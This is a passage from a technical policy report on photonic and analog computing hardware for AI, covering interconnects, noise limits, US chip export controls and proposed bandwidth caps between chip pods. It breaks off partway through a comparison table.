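Researchers have trained small models on photonic hardware. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* describes a core made of two modulators, a laser and a receiver that adds up electrical charge. Researchers used it to train networks that classify and group images of 112 by 112 pixels. The core performs 120 billion operations per second, about 1/3,300 of the speed each H100 sustained in the Llama run. The networks were so small that there was no reason to divide the work among devices.

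The University of Florida says in an announcement that its engineers trained a hybrid network 6.5 times as fast as an all-electronic one, with nearly 1,000 times the energy efficiency. The network uses light for feature extraction, the stage that picks out useful patterns from the input. A gain from moving one stage into optics may not carry over to language models, where training has to adjust weights in every layer.

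A different training algorithm could change the traffic between chips. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues, whose title describes optical training of large models with direct feedback alignment. This method sends the output error straight to every layer through fixed random matrices, instead of passing errors back layer by layer. The matrices suit optical hardware because they don't need reprogramming. In a pipeline spread over many devices, a broadcast from the last stage would replace the backward transfers between neighbours. Digital chips could use the same method, so the change in traffic would come from the algorithm, though developers are more likely to choose an unusual algorithm if their hardware runs it efficiently.

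### Light between the chips

Many of the photonic products that companies now sell to AI developers are optical links, which carry bits between chips but do no arithmetic. They give a device more bandwidth, which it would need if it had a faster photonic core.

Lightmatter has put its commercial effort into links. Its chief executive, Nick Harris, opens his post about the processor by calling the interconnection of millions of chips the problem to solve today, and presents photonic computing as something for the future. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, an August 2026 review, describes the company's recent products as overwhelmingly interconnects. The main one, Passage M1000, is a layer beneath other chips that connects them with light. Its total optical bandwidth is 114 terabits (about 14 terabytes) per second, roughly four times what one Rubin GPU can exchange within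 its rack. Lightmatter says it showed four racks of production hardware, including the M1000, at the SC25 supercomputing conference in 2025.

*AI-on-Chip Systems* predicts that, in the near to medium term, electronics will do the arithmetic and storage while photonics moves data between chips. Co-packaged optics is one step in that direction. It places the optical transmitters next to the processor so that electrical signals travel only a short distance. Gradients and activations would cross these links as bits, as they did between Meta's GPUs, at a rate measurable in bytes per second.

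## Links that carry analog signals between devices

An analog link would carry values between chips without converting them to digital form. It could represent them as the brightness of light, for example, and the receiving chip could compute with the signal as it arrived. Researchers have built or proposed several systems that come close to this, for running or training models.

### Netcast: weights sent over 86 kilometres of fibre

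Netcast is a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that lets small devices, such as cameras and drones, run a model without storing it. Sludds, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Delocalized Photonic Deep Learning on the Internet's Edge*, describe how a central server streams the weights over optical fibre to the device, called the client:

1. The server's DACs and modulators turn weights into brightness. Each colour of light carries one row of a weight matrix, one weight per time step.
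2. The client passes all the colours through a single modulator, which dims them in proportion to the input for that time step.
3. The client separates the colours, and one detector per colour adds up the light over the whole row.
4. An ADC reads each total.

For example, if a row has weights 0.5 and 0.2 and the inputs are 0.4 and 1.0, the detector receives 0.2 in each of the two steps, and the ADC reads the sum, 0.4. The client never holds the weights as digital numbers, so this is an analog link.

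Researchers built a transmitter chip in a commercial foundry and sent the roughly 89,000 weights of a model that recognises handwritten digits from MIT's campus to its Lincoln Laboratory and back, an 86-kilometre round trip. The model classified 98.8% of 1,000 test images correctly, compared with 98.7% for the digital version. In a separate test of 10,000 multiplications, the typical error was 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

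Sludds and colleagues ran the fibre link far below the speed its hardware could reach because each of its two 43-kilometre strands let through less than a hundredth of the light. They used only two colours and 1,000 time steps per second, so sending the whole model once takes at least 45 seconds. They call the test a proof of principle and calculate that with better components and 70 kilometres of good fibre, each colour could carry 250 billion weights per second.

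Netcast ran a model that was already trained. Training with the same scheme would require far more traffic than training on GPUs, because the client uses each arriving weight for one multiplication and one addition and then loses it. At one byte per weight, the client receives 500,000 bytes per million operations, while each H100 in the Llama run sent about 119 bytes per million. A GPU needs less traffic because it loads its weights into memory and reuses them for many tokens. A Netcast client could split the light among several modulators to process several tokens at once, but each modulator would get less light.

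Interference between neighbouring colours and time steps also limits the speed. By the formula Sludds and colleagues use, three terahertz of optical bandwidth could deliver roughly two trillion weights per second, which would support four trillion operations per second, 1% of what an H100 sustained. *Netcast* (2022), a separate analysis of the design's limits, is more optimistic in tone because it compares the link with a high-end GPU's memory bandwidth rather than its arithmetic speed.

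Radio can also carry analog signals between devices. *Disaggregated Deep Learning via In-Physics Computing at Radio Frequency* (2025) describes WISE, a system in which a central transmitter broadcasts weights to three clients. Each client multiplies the weights by its inputs in a mixer, the component that radios use to shift signals between frequencies. The researchers built the system and tested it on handwritten digits. *Machine Intelligence on Wireless Edge Networks* (2025) proposes a version that passes results from layer to layer without converting them to digital form. To keep it accurate, the designers train the model beforehand on a simulation of the radio hardware.

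### Pulse durations inside an IBM chip

*An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip with 34 analog tiles and 35 million phase-change devices. A tile represents each result as the length of an electrical pulse, from 0 to 255 nanoseconds, and sends 512 pulses at once on parallel wires. The receiving tile lets current flow through its weights for as long as each pulse lasts, so it can start the next multiplication without converting the results to bits.

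The team sent a million random pulses across the chip, and none changed length by more than 5 nanoseconds. With errors that large, a receiver can tell two values apart with certainty only if their pulse lengths differ by more than 10 nanoseconds. That allows about 25 levels, or between four and five bits, though most pulses presumably had smaller errors.

These pulses stay inside one chip. Counters at its edge turn them into eight-bit numbers, so data leaves the chip in digital form. The team's largest test, a speech-recognition model with 45 million weights, needed five chips, and no analog signal passed between them. The team ran all 2,513 recordings through the first chip, saved the results on a computer, fed them to the second chip and so on. The system got 9.3% of words wrong, compared with 7.5% for the software version. Like Netcast, it ran a model that had already been trained.

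Ambrogio and colleagues write that values must be converted to digital form for attention and for models that have to store data between steps, and training a language model involves both. IBM has since built a 64-tile chip with analog-to-digital converters and digital computing blocks, according to IBM Research, which also describes a planned accelerator that combines analog tiles with digital cores on one network of wires.

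### Adding gradients in the network

The all-reduce is an obvious target for analog links because it is mostly addition, and light beams are easy to add. *OptINC* (Fei, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes an optical circuit between servers that averages their gradients as the light passes through.

Each server sends its gradient in a format common on fast links, in which every pulse has one of four brightness levels and so carries two bits. Suppose four servers hold the eight-bit values 27, 30, 25 and 26, which average 27. In base four these are 0123, 0132, 0121 and 0122, and each digit becomes one pulse. Averaging the pulses digit by digit gives 0, 1, 2.25 and 2. Each unit in the third place is worth four in the last, so the extra 0.25 has to move there as 1, giving 0123. This step is non-linear, so the designers trained a small optical neural network to do it. The circuit then sends the four pulses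 for the average back to every server.

Each server sends its gradient once. In a ring, it would send 1.5 times as much data with four servers and almost 1.9 times as much with 16. An electrical switch that adds the gradients inside the network reduces the data sent by the same amount, but it has to convert the light to electricity and back and hold partial sums in memory.

Fei and colleagues designed circuits for 4, 8 and 16 servers with eight-bit gradients, and for four servers with 16-bit gradients. To connect more servers, they stack the circuits in two layers, which creates a rounding problem. If four groups have averages of 1.75, 2.25, 1.75 and 2.25, the true average is 2. Rounding each one down first gives 1, 2, 1 and 2, which average 1.5 and round down to 1. They avoid this by passing the fractions to the second layer in the last pulse, which must then carry more than four signal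 levels.

Fei and colleagues tested the method by simulating the training of an image classifier and an eight-layer language model. The language model's loss was 0.018 to 0.02 higher than with exact averaging, and each step took an estimated 17% less time. They left imperfections in the optical components to future work. Rare errors could also be large, because a wrong pulse can affect a high-value digit. In one simplified version of the 16-bit circuit, about one average in ten million was wrong, always by 1,024 on a scale of 65,536. At that rate, a gradient as large as Llama 3.1 405B's would have about 40,000 such errors per step.

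Even if the circuit works as designed, the servers still send and receive bits, and only the network between them is analog. An inspector could measure the traffic at each server as usual but would count about half as many bytes for the same exchange.

Two other proposals would combine light signals inside ordinary telecommunications networks. *The Dual Horizon* (2025) describes a network node that merges two passing signals without first converting them to electrical form. *More Capacity from Less Spectrum* (2025), which aims to fit more traffic into the same fibre, adds a way to separate the signals at the destination. Both are concepts, and neither paper tests the idea on gradients.

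### LiteCON: an analog training step on one simulated chip

*LiteCON* (Dang, Lin and Sahoo, 2021) describes a chip design that keeps most of the training step in analog form. Light does the multiplications in the forward and backward passes, and amplifiers compute the non-linear functions. Memristors, components that store a value as an electrical conductance, hold the weights and intermediate results, and the update circuit changes these conductances directly. Digital memory holds the images, and eight-bit converters translate between digital and analog form at the start and end of the process.

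The design exists only in simulation. Dang and colleagues report 98% accuracy on image-recognition networks, compared with 99.3% on a GPU, and about 30 times the training speed of an earlier analog design. The accuracy figure is hard to reconcile with their analysis of noise. They attribute 2.35 percentage points of error to the light-modulating disks, 1.45 to the interface between memristors and light, 1.2 to the memristors' limited number of states and 0.85 to the amplifiers. These add up to 5.85 points, and the error from the disks alone is larger than the 2% total error that 98% accuracy implies.

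No analog signal leaves the LiteCON chip. For larger models, Dang and colleagues suggest connecting several cores through an optical network on the same chip, but they didn't design one.

| System | Built or simulated | Task | Where the signal is analog | Does it leave the package in analog form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netcast | Built | Running a trained model, digits | 86 km of fibre | Yes |
| WISE | Built | Running a trained model, digits | Radio, to three clients | Yes |
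| IBM's 2023 chip | Built | Running trained models, speech | Wires between tiles | No |
| OptINC | Simulated | Averaging gradients in training | Optical circuit between servers | No, servers send and receive bits |
| LiteCON | Simulated | Training and running image classifiers | Inside one chip | No |

The two systems that sent analog values between devices only ran small trained models, and the two that addressed training exist only as simulations.

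### Noise over several hops

Every link adds noise, but a digital receiver can remove it. Suppose a link carries values between 0 and 1 with a typical error of 0.005, as in the Netcast multiplication test. If the sender uses only the four levels 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the receiver can round each signal to the nearest level. Rounding would give the wrong level only if the error reached about 0.167, over 30 times its typical size, so the receiver recovers two bits exactly and can send a clean signal onward. If the light's brightness is itself the value, every level is valid, so the receiver can't separate the noise from the signal.

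Errors from separate links are random and partly cancel, so the total error grows with the square root of the number of links, or hops. The signal-to-noise ratio in the table is the full range divided by the typical error, then squared and expressed in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. The effective bits are the resolution of an ideal converter whose rounding would cause the same typical error.

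| Hops | Typical error | Signal-to-noise ratio | Effective bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 46 dB | 5.9 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 40 dB | 4.9 |
| 16 | 0.020 | 34 dB | 3.9 |
| 64 | 0.040 | 28 dB | 2.9 |

Each fourfold increase in the number of hops reduces precision by one bit. (Sludds and colleagues put Netcast's accuracy at about eight bits because they compare the error directly with the full range.) Alo and colleagues give eight bits as the minimum for training. To keep that precision after 16 hops, each link's error would have to be about 18 times smaller. In the model that Zhu and colleagues use, laser power doubles with each bit of precision and rises tenfold with every 10 dB of loss, so the extra precision would take about 18 times as much laser power. Amplifiers can make up for losses in the fibre, but they add noise.

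The table simplifies what happens in a neural network. Noise in many inputs partly averages out when a layer adds them up, and developers can train models to tolerate it. But errors can grow as they pass through a network. As IBM's team moved more of the speech model onto the chips, accuracy fell faster than single-layer results had suggested, which the team attributed to errors spreading from the early layers.

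Digital links also correct errors by sending a few redundant bits that let the receiver find and fix the wrong ones. An analog link can only send the value repeatedly and average the results. Sending it four times halves the error, which adds one bit of precision but cuts the speed to a quarter. Zhu and colleagues list the need to restore signals between stages among the difficulties that turned researchers away from general-purpose optical logic.

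### Storage, switching and timing

Devices have to keep activations for the backward pass, sometimes for seconds, and light is hard to store. The 86 kilometres of fibre in the Netcast test delayed the signal by about 480 microseconds, so a one-second delay would take some 180,000 kilometres. Memristors like LiteCON's could store the activations, but they wear out with use. Digital memory is the practical choice, so the receiver has to convert the signal to digital form. Noise would then build up over only one hop, but the link would save little because it would only move the ADC from the sender to the receiver.

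Ordinary network switches read a digital address on each packet, so an analog signal can pass only through an optical circuit switch, which steers light along a preset path. Changing the path takes microseconds or even milliseconds, according to Fei and colleagues. They argue that this delay hardly matters because the communication pattern in training is known in advance. This holds for gradient exchanges and pipelines, but not for the expert traffic in a model like DeepSeek-V3, where the destinations change from token to token.

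Analog computing on a link also requires precise timing. In the optical averaging circuit, pulses from all the servers have to overlap. At 50 billion pulses per second, each pulse lasts 20 picoseconds, and light travels about four millimetres through fibre in that time. The fibres would need almost equal lengths, or adjustable delays.

Netcast has a related problem because different colours travel at slightly different speeds. Across three terahertz of bandwidth, the fastest and slowest colours would arrive about 37 nanoseconds apart after 86 kilometres, or about 370 time steps at ten billion steps per second. The server can correct for this by delaying some colours, but not for several clients at different distances at once. Between racks 100 metres apart, the gap would be less than half a step, so the problem is much smaller inside a data centre.

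### Measuring an analog link in bits

An analog link has a bandwidth in hertz, the range of frequencies its signal occupies, and a noise level. In 1948, the American mathematician Claude Shannon showed how these two limit the number of bits that a link can carry reliably:

bits per second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power).

The light from Netcast's transmitter spans three terahertz, with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 25 dB, or 316 to 1. The logarithm of 317 to base two is about 8.3, so the limit is about 25 terabits per second, or 3.1 terabytes per second. This is one of at least three defensible figures for the same equipment:

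| Method | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Values sent in the fibre test, counted as eight bits each | 16 thousand |
| Rated speed of the transmitter's 48 modulators when they send bits | 2.4 trillion |
| Shannon's limit | 25 trillion |

The highest figure is over a billion times the lowest. Shannon's formula gives an upper limit, and Netcast could reach only about half of it because it uses the brightness of the light and not its phase. The signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB also applies to the light at the transmitter. It would be lower after a long, lossy fibre, and at 10 dB the limit would be about 10 terabits per second. A regulator would therefore have to specify where to measure the noise and with what receiver, whereas the speed of a digital link is set by its design.

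Monitoring the traffic would be harder still. A digital network divides data into packets, and its switches can count them and record where they go. An inspector with access to an analog fibre could measure the light's power and spectrum to tell that the link is active and how fast the signal changes, but would have no packets or addresses to record. In Netcast, the weights are still bits in the server's memory before they reach the DACs, so a counter there could measure the traffic. A counter at the client's ADCs would miss most of it because the ADCs read only one total for about every 100 weights.

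Some proposals for limiting bandwidth rely on encryption, which works on bits. A client that multiplies the light as it arrives needs the unencrypted values. So does an optical circuit that adds gradients, even though the servers on either side of it handle bits.

Netcast's designers suggest a physical form of secrecy instead. With less than one photon (the smallest unit of light) per weight, anyone tapping the fibre, including an inspector, could learn only averages, not individual weights. In a laboratory test with extremely sensitive detectors, the digit classifier remained accurate at that light level.

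## The United States interconnect threshold of 2022 and its removal in 2023

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of fast chips to China, but only if the chips could also exchange data quickly with other chips. It dropped the data-speed condition a year later, after NVIDIA had designed chips to avoid it. The same revision deleted a paragraph on analog and photonic chips, which makes it harder to tell whether the main control still covers them.

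### Two conditions in one entry

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added entry 3A090 to the Commerce Control List, which covers goods that may need an export licence. A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met two conditions.

The first condition was a transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s to or from other chips, not counting ordinary working memory. The rate added both directions together, so a chip that could send 300 GB/s and receive 300 GB/s met this condition. The second condition was a computing speed, in trillions of operations per second, that came to at least 4,800 when multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip could meet it with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion eight-bit operations per second.

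Exporters needed a licence to send such a chip to China, and the Bureau would normally refuse one. The stated aim was to limit China's use of advanced computing for military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance. Because of the condition on links, the rule restricted chips suited to large training runs but not those meant to work alone. The entry also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher transfer rate, so a manufacturer could not avoid the rule with a software limit that the buyer could remove.

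A second entry, 3A991.p, had much lower thresholds. It covered any chip that performed at least eight trillion operations per second or had a transfer rate of at least 150 GB/s. But only anti-terrorism controls applied to this entry, not the new restrictions on China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the rule. At the time, the anti-terrorism controls required licences for Iran, Syria and North Korea.

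### The A800 and H800

NVIDIA soon sold two chips in China, the A800 and H800, that met the speed condition but not the link condition. They were versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. DeepSeek's H800s sustained 385 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 39% of their theoretical peak, so the peak was about 990 trillion. Multiplying that by 16 bits gives about 15,800, more than three times the speed threshold. Counting both directions, the H800's links could carry 400 GB/s inside the server and 100 GB/s to other servers, a total of about 500 GB/s, which was below the link threshold of 600.

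We can use the Llama 3.1 405B run to estimate how much the slower links would lengthen a training step. On Meta's H100s, the tensor-parallel exchange took about 0.7 seconds per step. On H800s, it would take 1.7 seconds, so the step would grow from 6.2 to 7.2 seconds, about 15%, even if Meta did nothing to adapt. A developer could reduce that slowdown by changing the layout, as DeepSeek did.

The threshold had little effect on training because it was far above what a chip of this speed needed. In the Llama layout, training speed would have halved only if the links had been as slow as 40 GB/s each way. The rule counted both directions, so that is 80 GB/s, less than a seventh of the 2022 threshold.

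### What replaced the link condition

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained in the preamble to its revised rule that it had learned of further chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. That passage does not mention links between chips, but an analysis of the rule by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that the Bureau removed the interconnect parameter around which NVIDIA had designed its chips for China.

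The new test uses two measures of computing power and ignores links. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is close to the 2022 speed measure:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per operation.

The 2 is there because a multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication followed by one addition, which are counted separately. The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. The area includes only parts made with non-planar transistors, which CSET explains usually means manufacturing processes of 16 nanometres or smaller.

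| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The Bureau added density to prevent what it called a workaround, in which a buyer replaces restricted chips with a larger number of smaller ones. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each have the same total as one with 4,800. If each reaches 1,600 on 270 mm² or less, its density is at least 5.92 and the control covers it. An older design that needs 600 mm² for the same performance has a density of 2.7 and is not covered.

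The Bureau's comparison counts computing power but not communication. Three small chips match a large one only if their links can carry the extra traffic. The Llama calculation showed that this traffic can be considerable when more devices share a layer. But the H800 had shown that buyers could tolerate slower links, and because 3A090 no longer had a link condition, manufacturers could give small chips links of any speed.

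Link speed can still indirectly affect whether a chip is controlled. Chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres are exempt from 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800. According to CSET, a socket for high-bandwidth connections is one sign that a chip is designed for data centres. A gaming chip with a TPP of 3,000 could therefore lose its exemption if the manufacturer added such a socket.

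### A reply that does not match the rule

One reply in the 2023 preamble contradicts this account. When a commenter asked how to calculate the transfer rate, the Bureau answered that it was keeping the parameter in the revised 3A090 and had rewritten the technical notes to make it clearer. But neither the new entry nor its notes includes a transfer rate, so the reply may be left over from an earlier draft.

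The parameter remained in 3A991.p at the same 150 GB/s. The Bureau also changed the notes to that entry, removing the only guidance on measuring the rate. Under the 2022 notes, exporters had to use the highest figure the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. The 2023 notes explain how to count operations but do not define the transfer rate.

So the regulations still contained a link threshold, but in an entry that did little to restrict sales to China.

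### Whether an analog core is a "digital processing unit"

One paragraph of the 2022 version of 3A090 covered "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" units, and a technical note listed examples, including units that compute with memristors, photonics or non-linear optics. The Bureau told exporters to multiply an analog unit's operations by eight, so an analog chip reached 4,800 at 600 trillion operations per second.

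Counting the operations was harder. A unit that combined N inputs into one output performed 2N − 1 operations, and every stored weight counted as an input. In Lightmatter's photonic processor, each output combines 128 inputs with 128 weights. Under a literal reading of the rule, N is 256 and each output takes 511 operations. Engineers would normally count 255, made up of 128 multiplications and 127 additions. If the processor's four cores together produce 512 outputs per nanosecond, it performs 262 trillion operations per second by the literal count or 131 trillion by the usual one. Multiplying by eight gives about 2,100 or 1,000, both well below the threshold.

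Commenters complained that the rule did not define an operation. The Bureau agreed that the measure was ambiguous and replaced it with TPP, which counts only multiply-accumulates. It also deleted the analog paragraph and the list of examples. It called the new entry a simplification and did not mention analog or photonic chips when explaining the changes. Since 2023, 3A090.a and 3A090.b have covered integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units" that reach the thresholds.

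The new wording is open to at least two interpretations. On a narrow interpretation, only the performance of digital units counts, because the 2022 text distinguished digital units from analog ones and the Bureau kept only the digital ones. A photonic processor would then fall outside 3A090 unless its digital circuits were fast enough on their own.

On a broad reading, a chip needs only one digital unit to fall under the control, and then all of its arithmetic counts. The note on TPP supports this reading because it sums performance over "all processing units on the integrated circuit", without limiting them to digital ones. Nearly every practical analog or photonic processor has digital circuits for control and memory. The preamble also describes the new paragraphs as an expansion of the control, which would be odd if they released a whole class of chips from it.

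A lawyer could also argue that an analog core with converters at its inputs and outputs is itself a digital processing unit, because it receives and sends bits. That argument would fail for a core that receives or sends analog signals directly.

The current note lists "in-memory processors" among its examples, but this does not settle the question for analog chips, because some in-memory processors are digital. The 2022 note had the same list, and the Bureau still included a separate analog paragraph.

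On the broad reading, the exporter also has to decide how many bits an analog operation has. The rule uses the bit length of the longest input to the multiplication, but inside the core the inputs are voltages or light. The table applies each approach to two designs. One is Lightmatter's processor, which performs 65.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. The other is a hypothetical chip with two of the analog arrays that Gokmen and Vlasov proposed in 2016, each of which multiplies 4,096 inputs by 4,096 outputs in 80 nanoseconds.

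| Reading | Lightmatter's processor | Two Gokmen–Vlasov arrays |
|---|---|---|
| Only digital arithmetic counts | Outside, unless its digital circuits qualify alone | Outside, unless its digital circuits qualify alone |
| All arithmetic counts, at eight bits | TPP about 1,050, outside | TPP about 6,700, inside |
| All arithmetic counts, at 16 bits | TPP about 2,100, depends on density | TPP about 13,400, inside |

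Lightmatter describes its number format as 16-bit, which supports using the last row. In that case, 3A090.a would cover the processor if its counted logic area were below about 350 mm², and 3A090.b would cover it if that area were between about 350 and 650 mm².

The area rule could overstate how advanced a photonic processor is. If the photonic parts used older, planar transistors and the control chips used modern ones, the multiplications in the photonic parts would count towards TPP, but the area of those parts would not count towards density. If nothing in the package used modern transistors, the counted area would be zero and the density undefined.

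The uncertain definition of "digital" matters less for today's photonic processors than for future ones. Lightmatter's processor is slow enough that 3A090 might not cover it even if it were entirely digital. A device ten times as fast as an H100 would have a TPP far above 4,800, so whether the control applied could depend on how "digital" is defined. A company can settle the question for its own product by asking the Bureau to classify it.

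### The wording in later rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprinted the whole of 3A090 in February 2025. The text still referred to digital processing units and in-memory processors and still defined TPP. A January 2026 rule takes its definition of TPP from the same technical note and does not amend the control list, so the wording appears to have still been in force then.

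The 2025 text also adds a presumption that 3A090.a covers any advanced logic chip a factory exports. The factory can rebut it by showing that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or with a statement of the chip's performance from a designer the Bureau has approved or authorised. Lightmatter's package has 50 billion transistors, many of which do no multiplication. If a factory made the package's control chips on a modern process, the presumption could apply to them whether or not photonic arithmetic counted towards TPP. The designer could still rebut it by stating the processor's TPP and density, but would first have to decide how to calculate them.

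### Memory bandwidth, and a limited return of link speed

By February 2025, the Bureau was also controlling memory bandwidth. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor) that delivers more than two gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This limits traffic between a processor and its memory, not between processors. It matters less for analog in-memory chips than for GPUs or photonic processors like Lightmatter's, because the latter two have to reload their weights.

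Interconnect bandwidth returned as a criterion in April 2025, when the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. NVIDIA had designed the H20 to stay below the 2023 thresholds. According to the company's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government instructed the company directly and did not add an interconnect threshold to 3A090. As the filing describes it, the criterion depends on data rates, not on whether the chip computes digitally.

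The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal for some chip exports. The Bureau now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, such as NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Exporters have to meet several conditions, including limiting sales to China to half the volume sold in the United States.

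The rule does not limit link speed, but exporters must declare each chip's interconnect bandwidth. An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples from every shipment to confirm that the bandwidth is no higher than declared. The Bureau also defines interconnect bandwidth, which it did not do in 2023. The term means the total data rate in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, including connections to the rest of the computer but excluding traffic between chips in the same package.

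Some chips reach memory elsewhere through their links, and a manufacturer might try to leave that traffic out of both the interconnect and memory bandwidth totals. To prevent this, the Bureau's definition counts any bandwidth to memory that is not interconnect as memory bandwidth. For the January rule, then, the government has a definition of link speed and a way to test it, and would only have to add a threshold to limit it.

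### Redesign and the choice of threshold

A limit on link speed has an advantage over TPP for analog and photonic chips with a digital boundary, because nobody has to decide whether the arithmetic is digital or how many bits an analog signal represents. Entry 3A991.p, for example, covers any chip with 150 GB/s of links, however it computes. The 2022 version of 3A090 lacked this advantage because a chip had to meet a condition on computing speed as well as one on links, so the entry needed a paragraph on analog units.

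A threshold on links alone would cover many chips that do little or no computing. Network switches move far more than 150 GB/s, and so does Lightmatter's optical interconnect, Passage M1000. Asked about 3A090, the Bureau said it had not intended the controls to cover telecommunications equipment or its components. A strict link limit would therefore need exemptions for such products, and those exemptions would need their own definitions.

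Analog links would bring back the problem of counting bits. Netcast's transmitter would carry 300 GB/s according to the rated speed of its modulators and 3.1 TB/s according to Shannon's limit, and the 2022 threshold lies between the two. Under the 2022 notes, the highest transfer rate in the manufacturer's brochure would have counted, but a brochure that gave only the frequency range would not have included a transfer rate.

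A more serious weakness is that chips are easy to redesign to get below the threshold, as NVIDIA showed within months. This is partly a problem with any threshold for a single chip, since NVIDIA also designed the H20 around the 2023 limits on TPP and density. But getting below the interconnect threshold took away less performance. A chip like the H800 would have to lose more than two-thirds of its speed to get below a TPP of 4,800, whereas getting below 600 GB/s meant giving up links that would have shortened a Llama training step by only about 15%.

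If the H100 and H800 both calculated ten times as fast on their existing links, the Llama step would take about 1.3 seconds on the H100 and 2.2 seconds on the H800, or about 75% longer. A fixed link limit therefore restricts a fast photonic chip more than it restricted the H800, unless the chip's developer uses a training method that communicates less.

The result also depends on what counts as one device. Under the 2026 definition, traffic between chips in one package does not count as interconnect. If a manufacturer put the equivalent of eight H100s in one package, that device would send 34 GB/s in the Llama run. The rule adds both directions, so this would count as about 68 GB/s, less than half the 150 GB/s in 3A991.p.

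## Proposals to cap bandwidth between groups of chips

Researchers who study how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty have proposed limiting bandwidth between groups of chips already in use. Each group, called a pod, would keep its fast internal links but have only very slow links to everything outside. A pod could still answer users' questions with a finished model (inference), but many pods could not efficiently train a large new model together. Export thresholds, by contrast, apply to individual chips when they are sold.

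A bandwidth cap works only if training sends far more data across a pod's boundary than inference does. During inference, a pod receives and returns text, while the activations stay inside. During ordinary training, each pod has to exchange a gradient as large as the model at every step. Inspectors could check a link's speed without seeing the model, the data or the code, so the owner would reveal few secrets.

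### Four ways to enforce a pod

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) traces one early version to a request for comments by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which raised the idea of keeping communication outside an authorised pod below 1 GB/s. Kulp and colleagues developed the idea in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation, and called it the fixed set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the chips in a pod could exchange data at high speed only with each other. A root of trust, a protected circuit that verifies the chip's software, would look for unauthorised changes and disable the chip if it found any. Chips in large clusters often fail, so operators would also need a secure way to admit replacements.

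O'Gara and colleagues propose a more flexible, adjustable cap. Every chip carries a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. Each chip may communicate with only a limited number of others, and only a trusted body such as a regulator can authorise a change to that limit. A developer with approval for a larger training run could get a higher cap without rewiring anything.

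Encrypting the interconnect is one way to enforce either version. Each chip encrypts everything it sends, and a regulator limits cluster size by controlling which chips receive the keys. NVIDIA's H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic on its PCI Express connection. O'Gara and colleagues expect that NVLink would need its own encryption circuits.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would put the limit in the networking equipment instead. A physical switch would set a pod's external connection to either about 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) or a normal speed such as 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Cameras and occasional inspections would confirm the switch's position. This works with chips that data centres already own, and they estimate that engineers could have it ready in under two years. Ansari also rates limits built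 into a facility as near-term, but considers limits built into chips speculative.

### How Scher and Thiergart arrived at 1 Mb/s

Scher and Thiergart based their calculation on Llama 3.1 405B and a pod of 128 H100s, the number that held one copy of the model in Meta's run. The gradient contains 405 billion numbers, or about 810 GB at two bytes each. The pod sends and receives this amount once per 6.2-second step, which requires 131 GB/s each way. This is a quarter of the 520 GB/s calculated earlier for exchanging the same gradient, because they assume two bytes per number instead of four and a central server that adds the gradients. With the server, each pod sends its gradient once instead of almost twice.

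Scher and Thiergart then assume that a developer trying to get around the limit would use low-communication training, in which pods exchange updates every 100 steps instead of every step, as in DiLoCo, and compress each update to a hundredth of its size. That leaves 8.1 GB of traffic every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. The compression figure comes from CocktailSGD, a 2023 method that shrank gradients 117-fold when adapting existing models, not training new ones. They call the combined adjustment rough and a large source of error.

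The estimate for inference starts from Meta's report that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 tokens of users' text per second. At the same rate per GPU, a pod of 128 would read 40,000 tokens per second. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one, and the pod has to receive 85 KB/s. It generates text about a fifth as fast, so it sends 17 KB/s.

The suggested limit of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) each way is about 1.5 times what inference needs and about a hundredth of what low-communication training needs. Sending one compressed update would take 18 hours instead of 620 seconds. The margin for inference is small, and Scher and Thiergart say that scaling up from 16 GPUs is a major source of error. But text compresses well, perhaps to less than one bit per token, which would widen the margin. Scher and Thiergart present the limit as an illustration and say that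 a real one would need developers' input.

### The same limit on a pod ten times faster

Suppose analog or photonic devices made the pod ten times as fast at both training and inference, with the same model and number formats.

| | 128 H100s | Pod ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training needs | 131 GB/s | 1.3 TB/s |
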